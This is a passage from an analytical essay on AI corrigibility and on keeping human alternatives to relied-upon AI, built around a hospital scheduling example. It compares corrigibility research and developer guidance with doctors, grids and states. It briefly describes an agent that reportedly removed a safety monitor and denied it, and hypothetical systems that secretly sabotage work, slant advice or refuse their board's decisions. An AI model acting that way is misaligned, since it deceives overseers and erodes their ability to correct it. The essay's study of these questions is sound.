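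If he is right, a small defect in the hospital system's corrigibility wouldn't necessarily ruin a handover, since the system would report the defect and help to fix it. But his claim doesn't cover agents that accept correction only because they share their overseer's long-term values. He says such an agent could become an adversary if its values diverged even slightly from the overseer's. Potham and Harms also suggest that corrigibility could reinforce itself, but only as a hypothesis to test.

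In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, Gillen argues that this process would stop too early. He compares it to building a cargo ship that can be tested only on a lake. The builder soon fixes every leak that shows up there, but the ship has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. By then the builder can learn nothing more from lake tests and needs a theory of how storms differ from lakes. Gillen argues that developers lack such a theory for AI. They can train away a failure they have seen without knowing whether they removed its cause or only taught the AI to pass the test.

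A cooperative AI may want to report its flaws but still miss some, because it is in much the same position as its developers when predicting how it will behave in conditions neither has seen. Gillen accepts that each problem they catch improves the odds somewhat, but he thinks the gains soon level off and considers this route to safe AI almost certain to fail. He also concedes that searching for possible flaws can make the risk look larger than it is.

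In *AI Corrigibility Debate Max Harms vs Jeremy Gillen*, Harms argues that focusing on corrigibility is the most plausible way to build superintelligent AI without losing control of it, while Gillen doubts that an early attempt would make such an AI behave better. Gillen worries mostly about AI that helps to redesign itself and thinks at length about its own goals. Hospital scheduling software might never do either, but an order to train its replacements and then stop would still be new to a system that had spent years scheduling operations. The hospital could rehearse the handover, for instance by having people take over one ward for a week every year. This would give the system practice at handing over and give the hospital several people who could run a ward, a modest standing alternative to the system.

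#### When the system fails suddenly

A system that has stopped working cannot teach people to take over from it, and a cyberattack, a vendor's bankruptcy or a fault so harmful that the hospital has to stop the system at once would leave no time for a handover. Holtman (2019), writing about much more capable AI, observes that discovering a loophole in an agent's goals "might not always be a survivable event". He concludes that developers should combine corrigibility with other protections, beginning with the safest initial goals they can devise. A hospital can apply the same reasoning to its staffing, because corrigibility helps only if people can get through the time between discovering a flaw and correcting it.

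The hospital could prepare for sudden failure without keeping all its schedulers. A few who could handle emergency operations for 40 days would give it time to train others for routine ones. If the failed system left a good handover file, those few could use it to teach the newcomers. A corrigible system could therefore reduce the number of schedulers the hospital has to keep, even if not to zero.

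#### When the replacement inherits the flaw

A faulty system may also train faulty replacements. If the hospital's software had wrongly learned to put quick operations first, its past lists would show that pattern. New schedulers taught from those lists could come to think that scheduling works this way, and a second AI system trained on the same lists could learn the same habit. Alexander raises a more serious version of this concern, in which developers use almost-aligned models to build and align the next generation, and the new models carry the old errors in a deeper form.

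This could happen even if the system were completely honest. It could warn the people it trained about the flaws it knew of, so they could avoid them, but it would pass on the flaws it didn't know about. To catch those, the hospital would need someone who had learned scheduling elsewhere, or at least theatre lists from before the system arrived.

A slow handover works well when the board can wait and either nothing is wrong or the board knows what is. The board must also be entitled to order the handover. If the system takes instructions only from the vendor, a hospital that wants to leave would need the vendor's permission to have its own staff trained, and should have secured that permission in the contract.

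### Where alternatives are needed

The loophole that Carey and Everitt found is the best reason to make alternatives part of corrigibility. If the definition leaves them out, a developer could certify a system as corrigible even though it had made itself impossible to give up. People also want AI to be corrigible so that they can correct it, and an obedient system that nobody dares to stop doesn't serve that purpose. But if the definition includes alternatives, a change in a customer's staffing can make a system no longer corrigible. The hospital's software would have stopped being corrigible the day the schedulers left, although its code was the same and the vendor might not have known they had left.

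One can also treat viable alternatives as a condition of safety separate from corrigibility, and Nayebi's results support this. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and net benefit to people are logically independent, since an AI can meet the requirements for accepting shutdown and still do more harm than good, or be beneficial and resist shutdown. To guarantee a net benefit, Nayebi adds the assumptions that the human is vigilant and that shutting down does no harm on average. Keeping these conditions separate makes it clearer who has to do what, because training a system to accept shutdown and hiring schedulers who can take over from it are different tasks, and neither accomplishes the other.

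The separation could let a developer ignore its system's part in creating the dependence. Suppose the hospital's software used every quarterly report to recommend dismissing the schedulers, accurately citing the savings but never mentioning what the hospital would lose. It would be reasonable to count this against the system's corrigibility while still holding the board responsible for its staffing decisions. AI companies' documents on reliance are relevant to whether developers would hold their systems to this standard.

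People may need alternatives only for some functions. Keeping a second way of doing everything would waste a lot of money, and much of what a hospital does can stop for a while. For each function, the board could ask whether patients would be seriously harmed if it stopped for as long as it takes to build a replacement. Triage cannot stop for even an hour, and emergency operations must be scheduled the same day. Many hip replacements can wait for weeks, drug orders can wait for as long as the stock lasts, and the system could stop writing its monthly report to the board without harming anyone.

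This seems the most useful answer for a hospital, and it is compatible with either view of what "corrigible" should mean. It would let the board keep a few people who can triage and run emergency lists, and leave the rest to a slow handover. But the board would have to consider how the functions depend on one another. If the monthly report, which seems dispensable, is also how the board learns about faults in triage, the board needs another way to learn about them before it can rely on its triage staff to step in.

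## Whether an aligned AI would keep people able to do without it

A defender of the divergence view can also reply that if the hospital's system really were aligned, it would have considered the danger that dependence poses to patients and warned the board before the schedulers left. On this view, an aligned system keeps people able to do without it, so nobody needs a separate safety rule about dependence.

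Relying on an aligned AI to preserve alternatives to itself is partly circular, because people want those alternatives mainly in case the system turns out not to be aligned, and they can't count on a misaligned system to preserve them. But a system that is aligned this year could persuade a hospital's board to keep its human schedulers, which would help protect the hospital against a bad update or a new owner next year. The system would be much less help against a flaw that was there from the start, since the same flaw might affect its advice.

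Even a system that really is aligned might not give the warning, depending on what it is aligned to. Suppose people at the dependent network still do one task, discharge planning, in which a team of nurses works out with each patient when to go home and what help they will need there. These nurses are also the last employees who know how patients move through the wards. With their help, the network could get theatre lists drawn up by hand within 30 days, rather than the 120 it would need without them. The board now asks the system to take over discharge planning as well.

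### Doing what the board asks

A system aligned to people's present instructions takes the job. It would have preserved a workable fallback just as faithfully if the board had told it to, so the hospital gets only as much protection as someone thinks to ask for. After several years without a serious fault, people may not think to ask for any.

OpenAI defends a target close to this one in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which discusses its public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI writes that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, not one for its models to pursue autonomously. It wants them to follow a chain of command, which ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, even when some people disagree with the result. OpenAI says this is because it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom.

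That is a serious reason, because a system that obeyed only the requests it judged good for humanity would take decisions away from the people it works for. But a board that is free to choose today may give up choices it would otherwise have next year.

### Looking after patients' welfare

A system aligned to patients' welfare would compare the harm from taking over with the harm from keeping the nurses. Suppose its discharge planning would spare three patients a year from harm. In the earlier example, a fault has a 1% chance of occurring each year and harms two patients a day until people take over. Keeping the nurses shortens that period by 90 days, which would spare 180 patients if the fault occurred, or 1.8 a year on average. That is fewer than three, so the system should take over. If the chance of a fault were above about 1.7% a year, it should advise the board to keep the nurses.

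But this chance is partly the system's estimate of its own reliability. A system that wrongly puts its chance of a fault at 0.5% gives the same advice as one that is that reliable, so the board can't tell from the advice which one it has. Clark (2026) argues more generally in *The Veto Variable* that a correctly specified welfare goal need not protect people's power to override it.

### Whether good care can replace choosing

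Discharge planning also involves decisions about patients' own lives. For example, an eighty-year-old woman may want to go straight home after a hip operation. The system predicts that two weeks in a rehabilitation ward would make a bad fall much less likely, and it could book her in despite her wishes. Philosophers call this paternalism, or interfering with a person's choices for their own good.

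John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) against interfering with people for their own good, partly because people usually know their own circumstances and feelings far better than anyone who would interfere. This reason weakens as the helper becomes better informed. An AI with a patient's records and those of ten thousand similar patients may well predict her recovery better than she can, though it still might not know how much two weeks away from home would matter to her.

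Mill's other reason applies even to a well-informed helper. He thought people develop judgment only by making choices, much as they develop muscles only by using them. He imagined automatons in human form that could build houses, grow corn, fight battles and try legal cases, and thought it would be a considerable loss to exchange people for them. On this argument, the woman loses something when the system decides for her, even if it decides well.

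Sarah Conly defends the opposite view in *Against Autonomy* (2013). She argues that people predictably choose bad means to their own ends, so stopping them can give them more of what they want. The woman may care most about living at home. If she refuses rehabilitation, falls in the bathroom and spends the rest of her life in a care home, respecting her decision will have led to her losing the life at home she was trying to keep.

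I find it hard to dismiss this for a single decision with a well-understood risk.

Conly's argument is much weaker as a case for letting a system make all of someone's choices. It depends on the care being competent, and a person who has stopped choosing may also lose the ability to tell whether the care is still competent.

The dispute's importance to a welfare-aligned system depends on what welfare is. If welfare is pleasure and the absence of pain, choosing matters only as a means, and the system should book the rehabilitation whenever that gives a better result. If welfare is getting what one wants, choosing is itself part of welfare for people who want to choose.

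Other theories treat autonomy as part of welfare. Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that people in modern societies can live well only if they largely direct their own lives. He held that this requires adequate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. L. W. Sumner, in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), identified welfare with happiness that is informed and autonomous, so contentment produced by manipulation doesn't count. A system built on either theory would have a reason to give the woman the facts and leave the decision to her.

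The system wouldn't necessarily have a reason to keep the nurses. The woman can direct her own life in a hospital that has no substitute for its software, provided the software asks her what she wants. People who define freedom as the absence of domination would want more than this. Making autonomy part of welfare protects patients' say in their own treatment, but doesn't by itself protect the network's ability to replace the system.

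### Keeping people able to judge and choose

A third possible target is people's continued ability to judge and choose, including their ability to judge the system itself and choose something else. Harms's account of corrigibility, in which an AI aims to keep its principal in control, comes close to this. If a hospital board asked such a system to take over discharge planning, the system would tell the board what it stood to lose. It might also propose a compromise, such as having nurses stay in practice by writing their own plan for every tenth patient before seeing the system's.

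This target needs limits. Requiring people to stay able to do everything themselves would rule out the division of labor in Smith's pin workshop, and the hospital needs a fallback only for work that can't wait. The target also has to be weighed against welfare, because leaving all the discharges to the nurses means losing three patients a year.

The board might hear the warning and go ahead anyway. The system then has to choose between respecting the board's decision and protecting the board's ability to decide differently later. Mill considered a similar problem and held that the law should not enforce a contract in which a person sells himself into slavery, because the seller uses his freedom to give up all later freedom. The hospital's decision is far less drastic, since it can train new staff in 120 days, so Mill's reasoning would make it hard to justify a refusal by the system. The case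 for refusing would be stronger if training took ten years or if nobody remained who could teach.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Developers' published guidance mixes these targets. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models. It says Claude should not foster reliance on itself that isn't in a person's genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person "would endorse on reflection" that kind of reliance. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, and Claude can just supply it. The case is different if the person has said they want to improve their skills. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

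Under this guidance, Claude would probably warn the hospital and then comply. On reflection, the board could well endorse its reliance. Askell and colleagues also want Claude to respect its business users' right to make reasonable product decisions without having to justify them, though Claude can voice concerns.

Askell and colleagues are stricter about oversight. They say that when priorities conflict, Claude should generally put not undermining appropriate human oversight above its other values, including its broader ethics. They reason that training is still far from perfect, so any given version of Claude could have harmful values without anyone knowing it, which is close to the first premise of the correction view. If Anthropic wants to pause Claude, they think Claude should comply even if it disagrees, partly because this "null action" is rarely harmful.

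Heavy dependence would undermine that last assumption. If the hospital's system ran on Claude, pausing Claude would force the hospital to cancel operations, and any other hospitals that used Claude would have to cancel theirs on the same day.

The constitution also says that giving AI systems irrevocable, high-stakes power calls for extreme caution, and that Anthropic wants to avoid doing so for now wherever possible. It recognises that people might give AI this kind of power by accident. In the hospital example, the board never votes to make the system permanent, but each dismissal makes it harder to remove.

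On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, care, and human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models that take more consequential actions need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Such judgment goes somewhat beyond following present instructions, though OpenAI still treats faithfulness to intent as the foundation.

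*OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, gives the most detailed account of the new text and compares it with the August version. If a request conflicts with a skill the user wants to acquire, GPT should briefly explain the trade-off and let the user choose between handing over the work and doing it together. It should not answer a request for help with an unwanted lecture.

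In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who once asked GPT not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks for a chocolate lava cake. GPT should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait a little before deciding. Placing the order straight away would ignore the earlier request, and flatly refusing would give it too much weight. The same method could work for a hospital board. Suppose the board resolved in January always to keep enough staff to manage without the system, then in June asked the system to take over discharge planning. The system should ask whether the board meant to make an exception. This method would help less if the board had never passed such a resolution.

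OpenAI also added a principle on oversight, which no instruction in a conversation can override. 日本時事新聞 reports that GPT must remain corrigible and treat its own judgment as fallible even when it is confident. It must cooperate when authorised people monitor, correct, replace or stop it, and must not obstruct them directly or indirectly. This would help with the overconfident system in the welfare example, but it doesn't ensure that a replacement exists.

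The two companies treat predictions about people's considered wishes a little differently. Anthropic's standard for reliance requires Claude to judge what someone would endorse on reflection. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI tells GPT to raise overlooked consequences and help the user reflect, but not to treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as a decision already made. OpenAI's caution seems right for the hospital, where the AI can ask the board. Anthropic's standard is more useful where asking at every turn would be absurd, such as when someone just wants some code. Mowshowitz complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model how to handle difficult cases. The cake is an easier case than the hospital because nobody else's health depends on it.

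Neither document guarantees that the models will follow it. Anthropic warns that Claude might not always live up to the constitution, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. In *Who's in Charge?*, some people regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them, which shows that people may reflect on their reliance only after it has done harm.

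### When every hospital makes the same choice

The "endorse on reflection" standard is about a person and that person's own reliance. It can give a bad result when many people's choices affect one another. Suppose twenty hospital networks use the same system, and each could keep a small standby team of schedulers for $1.5 million over the system's life. The cost of withdrawing a flawed system depends on what the other networks have done:

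- If every network has schedulers, withdrawal costs each of them 10, in millions of dollars.
- A network that has dismissed its own can borrow a few from the other nineteen, so withdrawal costs it 20.
- If only one network has kept its schedulers, the others will try to hire them away as soon as a fault appears, and withdrawal costs that network 40.
- If no network has any, withdrawal costs each of them 80.

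With the earlier formula and a 5% chance of misalignment, one network's expected cost, including the standby team, is:

| This network's choice | The others keep their schedulers | The others dismiss theirs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep its schedulers | 1.975 | 3.1 |
| Dismiss them | 0.9 | 2.4 |

Each network does better by dismissing its schedulers, whatever the others do. But when all twenty dismiss them, each has an expected cost of 2.4, compared with 1.975 if all keep them. With these numbers, the conflict arises only if a standby team costs between 0.8 and about 1.9. If a team cost less, at least some networks would keep one for their own benefit. If it cost more, keeping the teams wouldn't be worthwhile even for all twenty networks together.

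This can happen even if every board is careful. A board could study the table, predict correctly what the others will do and still endorse its own reliance. It would not endorse everybody's reliance, but a system that applies the standard to one user at a time never checks for that. The standard could be widened to require a rule that the board would endorse for all twenty networks, and all twenty would prefer a rule that made everyone keep a team. But the system at one hospital can't make the other networks keep their teams by refusing to help. If the other nineteen have already dismissed their schedulers, its refusal raises its own hospital's expected cost from 2.4 to 3.1.

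Someone who can act across all twenty networks could do better. The vendor could make its system refuse everywhere, but it profits from customers who can't leave, and the hospitals never gave it authority over their staffing. The networks could sign a joint agreement, or a health ministry could require each of them to keep a team or pay into a shared one. A ministry can make reluctant networks take part, and voters can remove the government that runs it if they dislike the result.

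Both developers do consider society as a whole. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, much as soldiers and officials have sometimes refused. But twenty boards trying to save on salaries are not seizing power, and there is no single order for Claude to refuse. OpenAI presents its five values partly as a way to handle tension between individual and social interests, and one of its red lines is that humans should control how AI is used and how its behaviour is decided. In another part of the passage Mowshowitz quotes, though, OpenAI warns against a model that privately decides "what future society should choose". That seems to rule out a system that overrides twenty boards to preserve the region's skills.

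OpenAI also wants GPT to get explicit permission before causing side effects that harm other people beyond what social norms accept. The loss of a region's last schedulers might count as such a side effect, but a hospital board could give permission for it. No instruction could override this rule before the October revision, which lets users override it.

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI write in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, that AI should "maximize human empowerment" and that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. Competition would let the twenty networks choose among vendors, which helps if one product fails, but it wouldn't by itself give any of them a reason to pay for schedulers.

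### Whether a system that withholds help still serves its users

A physiotherapist who makes a patient fetch her own coat is helping her, because the patient came to learn to walk again. Likewise, if the hospital board has asked the system to keep its nurses in practice, leaving some discharges to them is part of its job. Without such a request, the system would be withholding help that its user wants, and three patients a year would be harmed as a result, or sixty a year across twenty networks. Askell and colleagues are plainly right here that unhelpfulness is "never trivially" safe.

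It matters whether the system does this openly. If it secretly planned discharges badly so that the board would keep the nurses, it would be deceiving the people who are supposed to oversee it and giving them another reason to doubt everything else it told them. If it told the board that it would leave every tenth discharge to the nurses and explained why, the board could object, overrule it or buy another product.

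A system might still be justified in openly refusing for the sake of other hospitals, just as an engineer can be justified in refusing to approve a building that endangers its neighbours. But the engineer can cite a building code adopted by an authority over both the client and the neighbours, while a system acting on its own estimate of the region's needs has no such code. It could do more good by telling each board that its plan relies on other networks keeping their schedulers, and suggesting that the board check whether they have.

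## How reliance on doctors, utilities and states is kept correctable

The hospital network also depends on its surgeons, the electricity grid and a state that enforces its contracts. Losing any of these would hurt patients at least as much as losing the scheduling software, yet hardly anyone calls dependence on surgeons a safety problem. Someone who holds the divergence view can fairly ask why dependence on an aligned AI system should be different.

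People treat dependence on doctors, utilities and governments as a safety problem, but they have been working on it for so long that the precautions seem ordinary. A hospital, for example, keeps a diesel generator because the power sometimes fails and a patient on a ventilator can't wait for it to return. The hospital takes this precaution without suspecting the electricity company of wishing patients harm.

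Six questions help compare those precautions with what exists for AI. Do users have alternatives to the provider? Can they judge how well it performs? Can anyone punish it? Does it need its users? How long does replacing it take? Do its failures happen everywhere at once?

### Doctors

A patient who distrusts her surgeon can usually go to another one. She can't judge surgical technique herself, but she can ask a second surgeon to do so before the operation. A licensing body can stop a bad doctor from practising, and a court can award damages. Doctors also depend on patients for their income.

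These checks sometimes fail badly. Harold Shipman, a popular family doctor near Manchester, murdered at least 215 patients over more than two decades, according to the public inquiry into his crimes. His patients' trust was not evidence that he was safe. Another doctor reported the high number of deaths, but the police at first found nothing wrong. After they arrested him in 1998, his remaining patients could still get medical care from other doctors.

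A second opinion also can't be expected to catch a mistake that all doctors share. For decades, doctors in many countries advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, which raises the risk of cot death. A parent who asked a second doctor would probably have heard the same advice. Ruth Gilbert and colleagues (2005) estimated that a proper review of the evidence available in 1970 could have prevented over 10,000 infant deaths in the United Kingdom.

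Strikes offer some evidence of what happens when many doctors stop working at once. *Doctors' strikes and mortality* (2008) reviewed five strikes lasting between nine days and seventeen weeks, and found that deaths stayed level or fell in all of them. But emergency care continued throughout, and hospitals postponed non-urgent operations, which carry risks of their own, so the finding doesn't mean the doctors were useless.

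A larger review, *The impact of health care strikes on patient mortality* (Essex, Weldon and colleagues, 2022), reached a similar but very uncertain result. It combined 14 studies of hospital deaths, covering nearly 770,000 admissions during strikes. The risk of death during a strike was 0.91 times the usual risk, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.63 to 1.31, so the data fit anything from a large fall to a rise of almost a third. One of the studies, of 50 nurses' strikes in New York State, found that hospital deaths rose by 18.3%.

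Counting only hospital deaths can also make a strike look safer than it was. During a 2014 strike in Mombasa, Kenya, deaths at the main hospital fell by 37.5%, but attendance fell by 67.2%, so the death rate among people who came nearly doubled. The figures also leave out anyone who died at home.

In most of the strikes, other staff could cover the work, as in the hospital network that keeps schedulers on call. When junior doctors struck in Spain and New Zealand, senior doctors staffed the emergency departments. An Indian hospital trained other staff to care for newborns before a 69-day strike, and a Boston hospital hired replacement nurses. A 2010 strike in South Africa was closer to the dependent network's situation. Medical Xpress (2015) reports that doctors and nurses withdrew all services for 20 days, leaving one hospital open for 5.5 million people, and that the odds of death rose at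 one hospital.

South Korea's experience in 2024 falls in between. More than 90% of trainee doctors resigned over a plan to admit more medical students. *The association of nationwide trainee doctor mass resignations in South Korea* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) examines a hospital on the island of Jeju, where patients can't easily go elsewhere. The hospital lost all but one of its 84 trainees but kept about two-thirds of its doctors overall. It admitted about nine fewer patients a day than the previous year's pattern would predict, and the share of patients who died in hospital didn't change significantly.

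A large hospital in Seoul fared worse during the walkout. Its internal medicine department lost 36% of its physicians, and emergency visits to the hospital fell from 45,525 to 18,020 over six months, according to Lee and Moon (2026), *Changes in Patient Characteristics and Early Clinical Outcomes Among Emergency Department–Admitted Inpatients*. Among patients admitted to the department from emergency, the odds of dying within 48 hours were 81% higher than before, after adjustment for age, sex and existing illness. The overall odds of dying in hospital didn't change significantly. The admitted patients were sicker than before and the hospital transferred more of them elsewhere, so it is hard to tell how much harm the walkout did.

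The doctors' strikes support keeping an alternative for work that can't wait and letting the rest stop for a while. They provide little evidence about losing doctors for good, because none of the strikes in the 2008 review lasted long enough to test that.

### Electricity and shared software

Electricity users can't switch to another grid if they dislike theirs. They notice an outage at once, but they can't see how close the grid is to failing, so regulators and engineers have to monitor it for them.

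On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost power completely. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains how reasonable steps helped cause this. About half an hour earlier, power on the grid had begun to swing back and forth. The Spanish operator, Red Eléctrica, calmed the swings by reconnecting power lines, cutting exports to France and disconnecting some devices that hold voltage down. These measures also raised the voltage. Power plants disconnect automatically when voltage gets too high, and each disconnection raised it further, which disconnected more plants. The whole system went down in less than a minute and a half.

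As a safety measure, the grid automatically cuts off some customers when generation falls short, so that the rest keep power. In this case the voltage was already too high and the cuts raised it further, although investigators found that the grid would have collapsed anyway. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, blames many interacting factors, including gaps in voltage control, rather than a single fault.

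Neighbouring grids and prepared power stations made the restart much faster. A line from France was live again within 11 minutes and the link with Morocco within about half an hour (ENTSO-E, 2025). Several Spanish hydroelectric plants could start without outside power. Portugal had two such plants, but their first attempts failed, and one started only after about four hours and the other after about five. Full restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. Even a prepared backup may need several tries, which is a good reason for the hospital to rehearse using its own.

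Even this short loss of power probably killed people. Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, estimate that about 167 more people than expected died in Spain on the day of the blackout and the next two days, with a 95% credible interval of 28 to 300. They found no clear excess in Portugal, or in Spain over the full week. The blackout may have hastened the deaths of some very frail people by only a few days.

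People have to correct a power grid while it runs, because nobody would switch it off for months to discipline its operator. In Spain, regulation corrected problems with voltage control, but only after a blackout had cut power to 55 million people. New wind and solar plants had been required since 2020 to be able to help control voltage, but nobody had activated this capability, and conventional plants faced no penalty for failing to provide the voltage support they owed. The grid operator, Red Eléctrica, has since begun to let wind and solar plants help, and in April 2026 the regulator opened investigations into Red Eléctrica and four power companies.

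Software can fail just as widely even when customers can choose their supplier. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed Windows computers. BCI's *Crisis plans against third-parties* (2024) puts the number of affected devices at 8.5 million. According to This Week Health's *UCSD Study*, the disruptions reached more than 750 American hospitals. The median downtime was about five hours, and some outages lasted over 48 hours.

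CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file in less than 80 minutes, but many computers that had already crashed couldn't download the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. Some customers had stayed on an older version of the main program as a precaution, but they received the faulty file too. Customers can punish a bad supplier by switching to a competitor over several months, but they can't switch in five hours, so rival products didn't help that morning.

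The damage still depended on how CrowdStrike's customers had prepared. Lewis Silkin's *FCA publishes insights on operational resilience after CrowdStrike outage* (2024) reports that Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), saw minimal harm to consumers of the firms it regulates. Financial Institutions News' *FCA publishes lessons for operational resilience post-CrowdStrike* reports that the FCA advised firms to test updates and consider releasing them to one group of users at a time. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of the affected computers and waited a few hours, it might have crashed 85,000 instead of 8.5 million.

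### A law that requires a way out

Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to prepare to leave their technology suppliers, even those they have no reason to distrust. This requirement applies only to services that support a critical or important function, such as processing payments.

Before signing a contract for such a service, a firm must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace. The contract must require the supplier to keep working during a transition period while the firm moves to another supplier or brings the work in-house. The firm must also have an exit plan that identifies alternatives and sets out how it will get its data out. It must test this plan sufficiently and review it from time to time.

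The Act lists ordinary reasons for leaving a supplier, such as the supplier failing or its service getting worse, and these apply even if the supplier means well. European supervisors can also designate some suppliers as critical, partly because they would be hard to replace, and can fine those that obstruct inspections. The lawmakers' reasoning, which is close to the correction view, is that a bank that can't leave its supplier is a danger to its customers even if the supplier has never done anything wrong.

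An exit plan mostly protects against slow problems. During the transition, the firm still relies on the supplier it is leaving, as with Palantir's bridging support for the NHS. An exit plan would not have restarted the computers that crashed on the morning of the CrowdStrike failure. The Act has separate rules for sudden failures, covering backups and keeping services running.

British rules focus more on keeping services running. The FCA's *CrowdStrike outage* notes that by March 2025, the firms covered had to be able to deliver important services through severe but plausible disruptions. They can do this with a second supplier, trained staff or any other effective means.

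The European law would cover a bank that bought an AI service to approve payments. It wouldn't cover the hospital network, which isn't a financial firm, but the network's board could copy the law's main requirements into a contract. The board could write a plan for managing without the system, test it, and refuse to sign if the supplier wouldn't help the network leave.

### States

States are the hardest case, because a state can use force against the people who depend on it. In *Leviathan* (1651), written during the English civil wars, Thomas Hobbes argued that people should accept this, because without a common power over them they would live in constant fear of violent death. He thought they should submit to a sovereign strong enough to protect them and had no right to replace it, because they would disagree about when to do so and end up fighting.

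Hobbes gives a reason to doubt that alternatives always make people safer. Two governments that each claim to rule the same country are worse than one. Similarly, two AI systems that both had authority to order a hospital's drugs could order everything twice or each leave it to the other. An alternative is safer if it stays on standby and everybody knows who can activate it.

John Locke rejected Hobbes's view that people must choose between an absolute ruler and chaos. In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he argued that it makes no sense for people to seek safety from one another by submitting to an absolute ruler, who can do them greater harm. He also distinguished the dissolution of a government from the dissolution of a society. If rulers betray their trust, people can replace them and still live together under laws.

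He argued that people may resist before a tyranny is complete, because a right to resist is worth little once they have lost the means to use it. The case for taxing AI before people's labour loses its value rests on the same reasoning.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Albert Hirschman described two ways people can respond when an organisation gets worse. They can leave, as customers do, which he called exit, or complain, as voters and members do, which he called voice. The threat of exit can make complaints more effective, but exit can weaken voice if the people who care most about quality leave first. Hirschman's example was Nigeria's railways, which stayed bad even though customers could send goods by lorry. The customers most likely to fight for improvements had switched to lorries, and public money kept the railways running without them.

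The same could happen to AI customers. Suppose twenty hospitals use an AI scheduling system, and the two with their own engineers notice that it is getting worse. If those two leave, the vendor loses 10% of its customers but perhaps nearly all of its informed complaints. The other eighteen are then worse off than if the two had stayed and complained, unless the two tell everyone why they left.

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper argued that asking who should rule leads people to look for good rulers, when they should be asking how to stop bad ones from doing too much damage. His main test was whether people can remove a government without bloodshed. Elections let them do this, though they don't guarantee that the next government will be better.

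For an AI system, Popper's test is whether people can remove it without a disaster. The dependent hospital network fails this test even if its software is excellent. Alignment still matters, just as a politician's honesty still matters when there are elections. But the test suggests that a board shouldn't treat evidence of alignment as a substitute for being able to remove the system.

### Depending on a function or on its present holder

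People in all these cases depend heavily on a function, but usually much less on whoever currently performs it. Shipman's patients needed medical care, but another doctor could have provided it. Emerson's definition allows for this, because it measures dependence on a particular provider.

A utility can come under new control while its customers go on depending on the service, even where they have little say. When the British energy supplier Bulb failed in 2021, administrators took over the company. Its more than 1.5 million customers still depended on energy as much as before, and they kept their gas and electricity. This worked because the law already provided for a supplier's failure and because other owners kept the pipes, cables and power stations running.

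Changing a government is much less disruptive when its staff stay. Belgium took 541 days to form a new government after its 2010 election, but a caretaker cabinet and ordinary civil servants kept paying pensions and running the courts. In Iraq in 2003, the occupying authorities dissolved the army and dismissed many senior officials soon after the old government fell, so the state lost many of the people who kept it working as well as its rulers.

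The dependent hospital network made itself more like Iraq than Belgium when it let its schedulers go. It needs scheduling, which is unavoidable, but it has also come to need this system from this vendor. The earlier table of corrections put the cost of moving to a substitute at $40 million for a network without schedulers. With harm from an uncorrected flaw again ranging evenly from 0 to 100, the average loss from a flaw that only a new supplier can fix is

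40 − 40²/200 = 32

If a tested exit plan lowered the switching cost to 10, the loss would be 9.5, but the hospital would depend on scheduling just as much as before.

The distinction helps less if every available holder has the same fault. In the case of babies' sleeping positions, a parent could easily change doctors and still get the same bad advice. If all the AI products a hospital could buy had the same flaw because they were trained similarly, the hospital would need a different kind of holder, such as a person.

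### The same questions for AI

The answers for AI below describe a system that a hospital or company buys from a vendor today. Some of them could be worse for a much more capable system.

| Question | Doctors | Electricity grids | States | AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are there alternatives? | Many other doctors | No second grid, but generators and help from neighbours | Opposition parties, and emigration for some people | Rival products and saved versions, but human staff only if somebody keeps them |
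| Can users judge performance? | Partly, and other doctors can judge better | They notice outages but need experts to see the risk | Partly, with help from the press, courts and opposition | Yes where results are easy to check, less so elsewhere |
| Can anyone punish the provider? | Yes, through licensing and lawsuits | Yes, through fines and investigations, often after a failure | Yes in a democracy, through elections and courts | The vendor, through lawsuits, fines and lost sales |
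| Does it need its users? | Yes, for income | Yes, but they can't easily leave | Yes, for taxes, work and soldiers | The vendor needs customers, but may not need any particular one |
| How long does a replacement take? | Days for one doctor, over ten years to train a new one | Hours to restart, many years to rebuild | Weeks after an election, perhaps years after a revolution | Hours for an earlier version, often months for a new product or new staff |
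| Do failures strike everywhere at once? | Rarely, except for mistakes in what all doctors learn | Yes, across a connected grid | Across one country, but other states carry on | Often, among users of the same model or update |

An AI system can be replaced quickly when there is an earlier version to restore, but a single fault can affect many users at once. In the row on whether providers need the people who rely on them, the answers for both states and vendors may get worse if Kulveit and colleagues are right that institutions will come to need people less.

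### Why AI could be easier to correct

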